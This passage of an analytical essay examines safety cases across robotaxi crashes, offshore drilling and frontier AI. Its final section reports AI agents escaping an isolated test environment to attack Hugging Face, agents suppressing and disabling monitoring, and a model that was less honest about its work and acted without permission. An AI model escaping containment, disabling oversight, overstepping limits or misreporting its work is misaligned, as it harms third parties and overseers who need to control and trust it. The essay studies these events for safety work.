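Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sounded a warning when the operator looked away. It also set up a separate safety department. Uber made these changes voluntarily, but only after someone had died. They addressed most of the NTSB's criticisms.

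### The pedestrian under the Cruise taxi

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman had stepped into the crosswalk ahead against the signal. She passed in front of the taxi, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, and she ended up in the taxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

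Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed what the taxi did in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He worked from reports that Cruise had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent.

The taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it was not designed to handle two other road users hitting each other. She re-entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided her if it had braked at that moment, but it had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped.

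About a twentieth of a second later, the taxi moved off again. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull out of traffic after one. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent attributed this to three errors, about the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her, and the car's own position. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because a wheel was slipping, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

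Engineers call the manoeuvre a move to a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though Koopman points out that the risk doesn't have to be minimal. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he suggests that Cruise may have wanted its cars to pull over promptly because the city had complained about them blocking roads. The published report doesn't give the reason. If he is right, Cruise and Uber each fixed a frequent nuisance, blocked lanes at Cruise and false alarms at Uber, with a rule that was dangerous in a rare emergency.

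Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman thinks it quite foreseeable that a car will knock someone into the next lane, which seems right. The more important omission was the simpler possibility that any car that has just hit a person may have that person underneath it. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and investigated before driving on.

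A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software didn't recognise them as a trapped pedestrian. Koopman infers that the software's training data contained no such images.

Cruise had a human fallback too, a team of remote assistants in Arizona. The taxi contacted them but didn't wait for a response, and by the time they connected it was already pulling over. Koopman thought they realised almost at once that it was dragging the pedestrian, but Fortune (2024) reports that investigators couldn't establish exactly what they saw. Either way, they had no chance to prevent the manoeuvre. Cruise could have given them that chance by making the car stay still after a collision until a person had checked the scene.

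### What Cruise told the regulators

By 3:45 the next morning, at least 100 Cruise employees had received a message saying the taxi had dragged the woman. Cruise showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging. It showed officials the whole video but didn't mention the dragging, and some officials may have missed it because of a poor internet connection. Staff felt they had "dodged a bullet" when regulators didn't ask about it. Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA.

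The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later obtained the full video and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. According to Luu's notes on its report, the firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and left the assessment of Cruise's safety processes to people with engineering expertise. But Exponent's report also excluded safety engineering practices. So neither of Cruise's outside investigations established whether anyone at the company had ever argued that it was safe to let a car move by itself after hitting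 someone.

### Good averages and rare hazards

Cruise kept its taxis running after the crash. Its leaders cited the company's overall safety record and called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

Suppose human drivers cause 20 serious-injury crashes in 100 million miles and a robotaxi causes two, a reduction of 90 per cent. Suppose the robotaxi also mishandles a situation that arises once in 200 million miles, seriously injuring someone each time. Its expected total rises to 2.5, which is still 87.5 per cent fewer than human drivers cause.

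A city might sensibly prefer this robotaxi to human drivers because of its good average safety record, but that record doesn't show that the rare hazard is under control. Under the ALARP test, it also doesn't justify omitting an easy precaution, such as having the car wait for a remote assistant.

This problem is worse for learned software, because its engineers can't check a list of rules for one that covers people trapped under cars. They have to think of the situation and test it. But machine learning explains only part of these accidents. People at Uber chose to discard tracking history and suppress braking, and people at Cruise chose what the car would do after a side impact. An ordinary review could have questioned all of these decisions.

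### UL 4600 and Waymo's safety case

A standard for this kind of review, UL 4600, appeared in 2020. The product-testing organisation UL developed it with Edge Case Research, a company Koopman co-founded. The standard calls for the maker of an automated vehicle to produce a safety case that covers risk analysis, the design process and the validation of the software. It includes long lists of things that could go wrong, which the maker has to address or give reasons for leaving out, but it sets no pass mark. Before it came out, the NTSB expected it to contain little about testing unfinished systems, so it might not have helped much with Uber.

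In 2023, the self-driving car company Waymo published an account of the method and kinds of evidence it uses to build its safety case. This is more than Uber offered before the Tempe crash, but an outsider would also need the detailed claims and results to check whether Waymo has dealt with a particular hazard.

Waymo also publishes crash statistics. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes Waymo's claim of 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and reports that two independent analyses supported the company's claim to be safer.

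### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing its buses 19 times, once moments after a student had crossed in front of the car. Atlanta's schools recorded six more cases. Nobody was hurt, so the incidents did not worsen Waymo's injury statistics.

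Waymo said it had updated its software by 17 November. By 1 December it had received another citation in Austin, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children got on and off buses until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, and says Waymo refused. When CBS asked about the federal investigation, the company pointed to its overall record, as Cruise had.

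On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so people make this mistake too, but the Waymo car had behaved correctly until it received the assistant's wrong answer. A safety case that relies on remote assistants should include their error rate.

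In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus violations had happened after the company said its fix was complete (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This suggests that later changes may have worked, though schools were on summer holiday for part of that period.

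Waymo has had trouble with other unusual situations. In May 2026 NHTSA reported a recall of 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down for a flooded road without stopping (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, 2026). In November Waymo issued two more recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for how its cars responded to officers directing traffic (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, 2026).

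These incidents show that Waymo put cars on the road before it had dealt with several foreseeable hazards, and that it was wrong to consider the school bus problem fixed in November 2025. They don't refute its claim that its cars crash less often than human drivers.

### Who checks the argument now?

California requires permits for driverless cars and can restrict them. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. A state law passed in 2024 also allows police, from July 2026, to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

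California has also made companies report how often their test cars' software disengages. The NTSB cites Koopman and a colleague, who argue that this may encourage a company to let the software keep driving when it should hand over control.

In 2019, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA, the federal regulator, make safety self-assessments mandatory and evaluate them. NHTSA acted on problems with school buses and floods after cars had made errors in traffic. It has required companies to report crashes since 2021, but crash reports don't cover cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

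Britain has chosen to approve self-driving vehicles in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, they must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so by late 2026 it hadn't yet been tested by a case like the school buses. The Act also makes it an offence for a company to withhold certain safety information from the authorities, so a company that showed them a video without explaining it, as Cruise did, would take a legal risk.

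## Do safety case regimes make systems safer, and can accident inquiries tell us?

Britain plans to approve self-driving vehicles before they enter service, on the assumption that examining a safety argument prevents accidents. American officials had to decide whether to assume the same about offshore drilling after 20 April 2010, when the blowout preventer on the rig Deepwater Horizon failed to seal BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosions and fire killed 11 people and seriously injured 17. The rig sank two days later, and the well leaked for 87 days. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, called the oil spill the largest in offshore history.

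### What the rig's documents contained

The United States had no safety case regime offshore. Its regulator proposed compulsory safety management programmes in 1991, then let companies adopt an industry standard voluntarily and spent years monitoring their progress. In 2006 it published a study that linked most of 310 incidents to four things such a programme would cover, including hazard analysis and operating procedures. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), an industry group that included BP still opposed a compulsory rule. At the group's workshop in September 2009, seven months before the blowout, a speaker compared the rule to a hurricane, since both were disruptive and costly to recover from.

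The rig nevertheless had a document much like a safety case. A team from the rig's owner spent five days in August 2003 identifying hazards that might cause a major accident and the measures against them. The resulting document, Transocean's *Major Accident Hazard Risk Assessment* (2004), was meant to demonstrate that the risks were tolerable and ALARP. Leveson objects to tasks like this because the team knows the answer before it starts.

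BP's own assessment of risks at the Macondo well covered stuck pipes and the loss of drilling fluid into the rock, which are fairly common problems, but not a blowout. The Chemical Safety Board also found that Transocean's safety-critical procedures dealt with injuries to individual workers and minor spills, not with losing control of the well. Both companies had adopted better practices in their corporate policies but didn't apply them at Macondo.

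Under a safety case regime, a regulator could have asked BP why its assessment of an oil well left out blowouts, but only if somebody had noticed the omission. Australia had a safety case regime when the Montara well blew out in 2009. In *The barrier-based system for major accident prevention*, Hoffman and Wilkinson call the technical causes of that blowout and BP's "eerily similar" and put the difference in consequences down to chance. The comparison is not a fair test of whether such a regime makes wells safer, because Australia's safety regulator didn't examine wells.

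### Should America have copied the North Sea?

The presidential commission on the spill recommended that operators write safety cases, starting with wells in more than 5,000 feet of water and in other high-risk areas such as the Arctic. The Interior Department, which housed the regulator, had already said it would require them for floating rigs.

Steinzor (2011), a law professor at the University of Maryland, argued in *Lessons from the North Sea* against requiring safety cases for American offshore facilities. She noted that the regulator had 55 inspectors for about 3,500 facilities, and cited a consultant's estimate that the safety case for a medium-sized North Sea platform is 390 to 610 pages long. If every American facility had a 500-page safety case, each inspector would have about 32,000 pages to read. The commission's proposal would have started with far fewer facilities, but they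 would have been the hardest to assess.

She also objected to secrecy. British offshore safety cases are confidential, so academics and campaigners can't check them, whereas American pollution permits are public. This is a good reason to change how Britain runs its regime, but not to reject safety cases, since a regulator could require them and publish them. The Chemical Safety Board later listed publishing safety documents as one feature of an effective system.

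Steinzor was less convincing about money. She wrote that British rules limited spending to £1 million for each life saved, far below the $8.8 million used by America's Environmental Protection Agency. But earlier in the same paper, she reported that the British regulator generally multiplied the value of a life by six, which gives about $9.5 million, slightly more than the American figure. Her criticism of the maximum risk that Britain tolerated for offshore workers was stronger. The limit was a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year, or about 3 per cent over a 30-year career. ALARP requires companies to reduce the risk below this limit if they reasonably can, but the limit is still high.

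BP had worked under the British regime for years, and Steinzor asked why it hadn't brought good habits to the Gulf. That failure counts against the claim that writing safety cases permanently changes a company's culture. It is weaker evidence about whether the regime made BP safer in the North Sea, where a regulator was examining its arguments.

In October 2010 the US government made the previously voluntary programme compulsory. Weaver (2014) wrote in *The Role of the Regulator* that the new system was meant to mimic many principles of North Sea safety cases, but the Chemical Safety Board did not think it did so adequately. A company could complete the required hazard analysis without reducing any hazard, because the rules contained no goal like ALARP. The Board recommended that companies show in writing that they had reduced major risks to ALARP, and that qualified officials review the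 documents and be able to demand changes. It also wanted elected worker representatives who could stop unsafe work. *After the spill*, by Kulinowski and Kaszniak, reports that the government still hadn't fully implemented the Board's recommendations ten years after the accident.

The Board chose these features by comparing regulation in several countries and looking for gaps that had contributed to the blowout. This is a reasonable way to find out what the Gulf lacked, but researchers need accident records from places that have the features to learn how much difference they make.

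### The North Sea after 1992

By 30 November 1995 Britain's Health and Safety Executive had accepted safety cases for 225 existing installations and refused none, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. It accepted many of them only after the operators had committed to major improvements, so the lack of refusals does not by itself show that the regulator was lenient. An official evaluation in 1995 estimated that the regime had reduced the average risk to an individual worker by about 70 per cent.

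That figure came from a sample of the operators' own figures, not from a count of deaths, and the operators had an interest in showing that their spending had worked. HSE was also introducing separate rules on fires, explosions and emergency response, so it would be hard to tell how much of any improvement was due to the safety cases.

Supporters also point out that the British North Sea has had no catastrophe on the scale of Piper Alpha since. Steinzor counts two catastrophic accidents there, in 1965 and 1988, both before the regulations of 1992. If the risk had stayed the same from 1965 to 2010, the chance of both falling in the first 27 of those 45 years would be

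(27/45)² = 0.36

so the absence of later disasters is weak evidence.

Gas and oil leaks happen much more often than disasters, so they are easier to study. Researchers led by academics at Aberdeen University examined leaks from 1995 to 2011, allowing for the type and location of each installation, water depth, production and the oil price. Energy Voice reported that they found a significant decline in leaks across the industry. The researchers also noted that very little evidence had previously connected the reforms to better safety.

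This is the most careful of the British studies, but it measures a trend within the regime and has no earlier baseline, since every installation needed an accepted safety case by the end of 1995. Other things could have caused the decline. HSE's *Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases Down in 2001/2* describes a separate campaign against leaks, in which inspectors targeted the worst-performing installations. The decline was also not steady, since HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* reports that major and significant leaks had recently increased.

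Steinzor reports that HSE inspected 100 installations and found the plant in poor condition on more than half of them. Ventilation systems that should keep gas and smoke out of the crew's refuge failed to some degree in 64 per cent of tests. This is good evidence that an accepted safety case did not keep equipment in working order. Showing that the safety case regime was worse than American regulation would require the same tests in the Gulf.

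### Comparing injuries

Steinzor compared injury figures that drilling companies reported to their trade association. The table adds up her figures for the three years she gives, 2007 to 2009.

| | US waters | European waters |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 113 million | 106 million |
| All recordable injuries, per million hours | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Injuries that led to restricted work, per million hours | 2.1 | 1.0 |
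| Injuries that led to time off, per million hours | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Deaths | 5 | 1 |

European waters had 17 per cent fewer recordable injuries per hour than American waters, but over 50 per cent more injuries that led to time off. This may be partly because companies treat injured people differently. An American worker with a sprained wrist, for example, may have been more likely to stay at work on lighter duties. The difference in deaths looks large but could be due to chance, because even if the risk had been equal, at least five of the six deaths would have fallen in American waters about one time in eight.

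Companies reported voluntarily, nobody audited the figures, and the American injury categories for 2008 add up to four more than the stated total. Steinzor accepted that the figures were only rough indicators and that slips and falls are a poor guide to the risk of a blowout. She concluded that the two records were closer than one would expect if British regulation were as good as its supporters claimed. Her conclusion seems fair, but her European figures cover more than British waters.

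Comparing Britain with Norway would remove some of these problems, because the two countries drill in the same sea. But Norway, like Britain, sets goals and expects companies to work out how to meet them, and it has a formal system for bringing workers, companies and the regulator together. The Chemical Safety Board treats the two models as similar in many respects, though with clear differences. We might therefore learn from a difference in accident rates which version of goal-setting works better, but we would learn much less about how safety cases compare with prescriptive rules.

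### An admission from supporters

Leveson has complained that nobody has demonstrated the benefit of safety cases. In 2020 Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, three researchers at York, where much of the method originated, largely agreed with her. They wrote that the evidence for the value of safety cases was weak and that their field risked "a crisis of legitimacy".

The main study they could point to was one Rinehart and colleagues did for NASA in 2017. It identified seven claims made for safety cases, including that they organise information better than conventional methods and make certification more efficient. The support for these claims came entirely from published literature, little of it systematic, and from interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Practitioners are often positive about safety cases and know things about the work that outsiders don't, but many have also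 spent years learning to write safety cases, and few would have seen the same system assessed in two ways.

Habli and his colleagues gave a good argument against abandoning safety cases for this reason. Hardly any safety activity has better evidence, because major accidents are rare and the alternatives are just as hard to test. A regulator who replaced safety cases with prescriptive rules could not claim that the rules had been shown to work better. They thought researchers should ask where a safety case regime works better than the alternatives, and why.

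The reply is a better argument for keeping an existing regime than for creating a new one. Safety cases take money and engineers' time away from other safety work, so a country without them would have to give up some of that work to adopt them. It would also be odd if people who want operators to prove their systems safe didn't have to provide evidence for their own method. The three researchers seem to accept this, since they end by calling for a research programme.

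### What people think they would have known

Good statistics are lacking, so much of the argument for and against safety cases comes from accident inquiries. The people who write the inquiry reports know the outcome, and psychologists have shown that knowing the outcome changes people's judgement.

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff had people read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. He didn't tell one group what had happened, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes was the real one.

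| Outcome | Estimate from people told nothing | Estimate from people told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

People judged an outcome more likely when they believed it had happened. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome, and they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen. So an inquiry chairman who promises to ignore hindsight probably can't do so completely.

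These were short puzzles about history and similar subjects, and an inquiry that works for two years with thousands of documents may do better or worse. But the effect is a reason to trust some findings of the Nimrod Review more than others. Haddon-Cave thought the ruptured duct on another Nimrod in 2004 should have been a wake-up call. It was one of many incidents in the RAF that year, and it looks much more significant once you know that a hot duct later ignited fuel on XV230. His finding that QinetiQ's representatives signed off reports they hadn't read is easier to trust, because that would have been wrong even if no aircraft had crashed.

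### The organisations nobody investigated

Inquiries also study only the systems that failed. Steinzor wrote that it was hard to think of a single inquiry into a major industrial disaster that blamed bad luck at a well-run company with a rigorous regulator. Inquiries repeatedly found neglected safety and weak regulation instead. She took this as evidence that neglect causes disasters, and she may well be right. But investigators who look hard enough can find neglect almost anywhere, including at companies that never have a disaster.

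Suppose that 1,000 installations have safety cases, 800 of which are out of date, and that ten installations have a serious accident.

| | Serious accident | No serious accident |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date safety case | 8 | 792 |
| Up-to-date safety case | 2 | 198 |

In this example, the accident rate is 1 per cent whether the safety case is up to date or not, so the state of the documents made no difference. Investigators who examine only the ten accidents will correctly report that 80 per cent involved an out-of-date safety case, and a reader could wrongly conclude that updating the documents would prevent most accidents. Looking only at failures can also hide a real danger. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers looked only at the flights with damaged O-rings and missed how much more often damage happened in the cold.

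Counting famous accidents can't show whether safety case regimes make systems safer. The Nimrod and Montara accidents happened under such regimes, while Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon didn't, but nobody can calculate accident rates from these cases without knowing how many systems each kind of regulation covered.

An inquiry can still establish a great deal about its own accident. Investigators showed, without needing a comparison group, that the Nimrod's safety case listed a fire suppression system that didn't exist and that BP's assessment left out blowouts. One accident is also enough to disprove a claim that something can't happen. Inquiries are much weaker evidence for general claims, such as that safety cases should be shorter or that outsourcing makes them worse. They are a good source of such ideas, but researchers have to test the ideas on organisations that didn't have an accident.

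### Did the Nimrod Review blame the right things?

Critics of the Nimrod Review, including the campaigner who thinks it blamed the wrong officers, argue that the Ministry of Defence already had sound airworthiness rules but had stopped applying them. If they are right, the Ministry didn't need new rules.

Plenty of evidence supports the claim about rules. QinetiQ broke existing regulations, and the Nimrod project team ignored its own safety plan. If people were breaking good rules, new ones shouldn't have helped much, and the new regulator did keep finding poor safety cases.

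But some of the old rules were poor, such as the guidance that treated a safety case as a set of documents. The old system also lacked a strong regulator outside the chain of command to notice when people broke the rules. Creating one was a sensible response even if the critics are right about most of the rulebook.

The claim about blame is harder to judge. The critics say the officers had no right of reply. George Baber, Sir Sam Cowan and Sir Malcolm Pledger did give evidence to the Review, but that is different from answering specific criticisms before publication. Blame also depends on how other people in similar jobs behaved. The Ministry had about 100 project teams, and Haddon-Cave believed that the faults in the Nimrod safety case were common in other military ones. If most team leaders were accepting poor safety cases, Baber was unlucky as well as careless, and more of the responsibility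 belongs to the people who ran the system.

Haddon-Cave investigated the Nimrod team closely because its aircraft crashed, so the Review can't show whether the team was worse than other teams. Being typical wouldn't excuse the team for approving reports it hadn't read carefully.

### Studies that would help

Researchers could deal with both hindsight bias and selection bias by reviewing old safety cases blind. HSE has accepted North Sea safety cases for decades and keeps records of leaks. Researchers could take safety cases from platforms that later had a major leak and from similar platforms that didn't, remove identifying details, and ask engineers to look for serious errors. If 60 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second contained a serious error, about 40 safety cases from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

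This would test whether platforms with better safety cases have fewer leaks. It wouldn't prove causation, because a company that employs good engineers will probably both write better safety cases and maintain its pipes well. The study also couldn't show whether the regime itself was worth having, because every platform in it would be under the same regime.

Habli and colleagues suggest comparing methods on real projects. In their example, researchers would compare a software safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the documents an existing aviation standard requires. The researchers would check whether engineers understood the dangers better, then count software-related incidents over five years. Habli and colleagues expect a more rigorous argument to make little difference to a familiar system, such as an airliner's wheel brakes, but to reduce incidents with a new one, such as software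 that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. They admit the study would be expensive and that few managers would pay to do the same work twice. They think case studies of single projects are more realistic, although these would bring back some of the problems of comparing unlike systems.

The best place to test whether safety cases improve safety may be a regime that is still expanding, such as the one for England's high-rise buildings. When the Building Safety Regulator next calls in a large number of buildings, it could choose the order by lottery among those of similar height and construction. A year later, inspectors who didn't know which buildings had written safety cases could check fire doors, alarms and cladding in those buildings and in the ones still waiting. Some of the waiting buildings should get an ordinary inspection that costs about as much as a safety case. Otherwise, any improvement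 could be due to the extra attention and money rather than the safety case itself.

The researchers would need to count defects because fatal fires are too rare. If 30 per cent of buildings normally had a serious defect and safety cases cut this to 20 per cent, a study with about 290 buildings in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If the study counted catastrophic fires instead, and safety cases halved the rate from one per 10,000 buildings each year, it would need about 470 years with 1,000 buildings in each group to have the same chance.

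## Which of these failures could recur, or have recurred, in frontier AI?

The law requires owners of high-rise buildings in England to write safety cases, whereas AI developers have mostly adopted them voluntarily, and only recently. Buhl and colleagues proposed them in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) as a way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release. Britain's AI Security Institute started a research agenda on safety cases the same year, and its researchers wrote several outline cases.

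OpenAI adopted the idea after July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked another company while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. OpenAI called a full safety case "an aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before release.

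Under OpenAI's September guidelines, the managers who run the training are accountable for the safety case, and it counts in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. Its readers are the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. An internal Safety Advisory Group may also review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI has published its guidelines and a description of the process, but neither contains a finished safety case.

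Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also included safety cases in their safety frameworks. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes a commitment to an "affirmative case" that the developer has identified the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind's internal councils review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around risk reports, which assess the dangers its models pose.

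### Which failures have appeared?

In the table, "seen" means the failure has a documented example in frontier AI. "Plausible" means the conditions for it exist but there is no clear public example, and "unsupported" means the public evidence gives little reason to expect it.

| Failure | Earlier example | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| People relied on a safeguard that didn't work | Nimrod, Montara | Seen |
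| Writers started the safety case after the design was settled | Old military aircraft | Seen in research papers, plausible at companies |
| Engineers carried claims over from an earlier version | Ariane 5, Boeing 737 MAX | Plausible |
| Assessors had too narrow a job | Cambrian Coast line | Seen |
| Competition or deadlines weakened safety commitments | Nimrod, Challenger | Seen |
| People got used to warning signs | Challenger, Columbia | Plausible |
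| No outsider had to approve the activity | Uber's tests in Arizona | Seen in the United States |
| Authors looked mainly for evidence of safety | Nimrod | Plausible |
| Consultants who had never seen the system wrote the case | British military aircraft | Unsupported |

The last grade could change if safety cases become compulsory and developers start buying them in.

Much of the evidence concerns OpenAI, because it published long reports on its incidents and California is suing it. This doesn't show that OpenAI is more careless than its competitors, because a company that disclosed nothing would look better in this table.

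### Test environments that weren't isolated

In July 2026 OpenAI tested models with strong hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on those models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later, which would mean that OpenAI's monitoring failed as well as its isolation.

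The failure recurred in September, when an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that traces similar incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigured tests from one outside firm. A shared supplier's mistake can therefore affect several companies.

The Nimrod safety case relied on a fire suppression system that didn't exist, while OpenAI relied on isolation that was weaker than people believed. OpenAI had not yet introduced safety cases, so July's attack is evidence of a false safety assumption rather than of a bad safety case. A safety case written that month could easily have contained the same assumption and would still have looked reassuring.

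OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone and now combines several layers of protection, including monitoring, so that one can catch what another misses. This works best if the layers fail independently. Suppose, using invented figures, that isolation fails in one training run in 1,000 and monitoring misses one escape in 100. If the failures are independent, an escape will go unnoticed once in 100,000 runs. But if half the agents that can escape can also switch off the monitoring, an escape will go unnoticed about once in 2,000 runs.

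At Fukushima, one flood disabled several backup generators. A similar failure could occur in frontier AI, where the system that the safeguards are supposed to control may itself defeat them, and may be looking for a way around them. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

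### Safety cases for finished models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises research on AI safety cases for borrowing the name from other industries while leaving out much of the method. Most of the proposals it reviews focus on whether to release an existing model. The developer tests the model, finds nothing too dangerous, and argues that it is safe to deploy.

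Feakins and colleagues compare AI safety cases with those in aerospace, where engineers test engines by firing birds at them but also base their argument on the design decisions that made the engine strong. An AI developer that starts its safety case after training has fewer options. If testers find that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer can train it to refuse or add a filter, but it is too late to leave the relevant material out of the original training data.

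They think this approach risks producing paper safety. Their alternative starts with a hazard log and a duty holder who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. They illustrate it with a GSN diagram covering two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that deceptively behaves as if it shares its developer's aims. The evidence on each hazard comes from development, release and later monitoring.

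Their use of ALARP is less convincing. They acknowledge that even a negligible chance of human extinction would seem to make the severity infinite, and suggest that ALARP eases this problem, but it may make it worse. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, an expected loss of 8,000 lives. At about $9.5 million a life, the figure derived earlier from British offshore practice, the developer should be willing to spend $38 billion on a safeguard that halves the chance.

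Nobody can measure that chance, either. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the probability that smarter-than-human AI will cause human extinction at around 50 per cent, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Other experts think the probability is tiny. Because estimates differ so much, a developer could use ALARP to justify almost any decision by choosing which estimate to use.

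The criticism that AI safety cases start too late is much stronger, although Feakins and colleagues examined research papers and outlines rather than a company's internal documents. It also fits some company policy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, but during development only for models at the "Critical" level. July's attack happened during testing. In August OpenAI said the framework was outdated and that the company was rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

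The September guidelines partly address the criticism because they call for a safety case during training. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. By that stage, a model has usually learned most of what it knows from vast amounts of text.

### Does evidence about one model apply to the next?

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In internal tests, the successor was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with a task without asking for permission, even though its version number suggests a small change. The Wall Street Journal reported these results in passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

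If OpenAI had reused its argument for GPT-6 Astra, the argument would have been wrong. OpenAI tested the new model instead, so it avoided the mistake that destroyed Ariane 5, but the case shows how easily a developer could make it.

Tests of isolation can go out of date as models improve. OpenAI now has its strongest models try to break out of their environments. If they fail, that shows the environment can hold those models, but the next model may be a better hacker. The September guidelines recommend attacking the environment with saved copies of the model still in training. These copies are closer in ability to the model the environment must hold, although that model may keep improving after each copy is saved.

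A faulty model can also affect later ones directly. Developers use models to write training data and to grade other models' answers. If the grader rewards dishonest answers, the next model may learn to give them, and a safety case for the new model might never mention the old one. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should be able to trace every such use of a misaligned model, meaning one that doesn't behave as its developers intended. Boeing lacked similar tracing for the 737 MAX, whose safety assessment didn't keep up with changes to MCAS.

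### Four assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, the day California sued it, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its work from inside the company.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
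| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training | Six weeks; no publishing of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

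Some of these terms are better than those in earlier accidents. Apollo will publish its methods and list any questions it couldn't answer, which would have been very useful on the Cambrian Coast line. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens the published evidence. Transluce will see documents from OpenAI's safety cases, so at least one outside organisation can compare some of the claims with the tests behind them.

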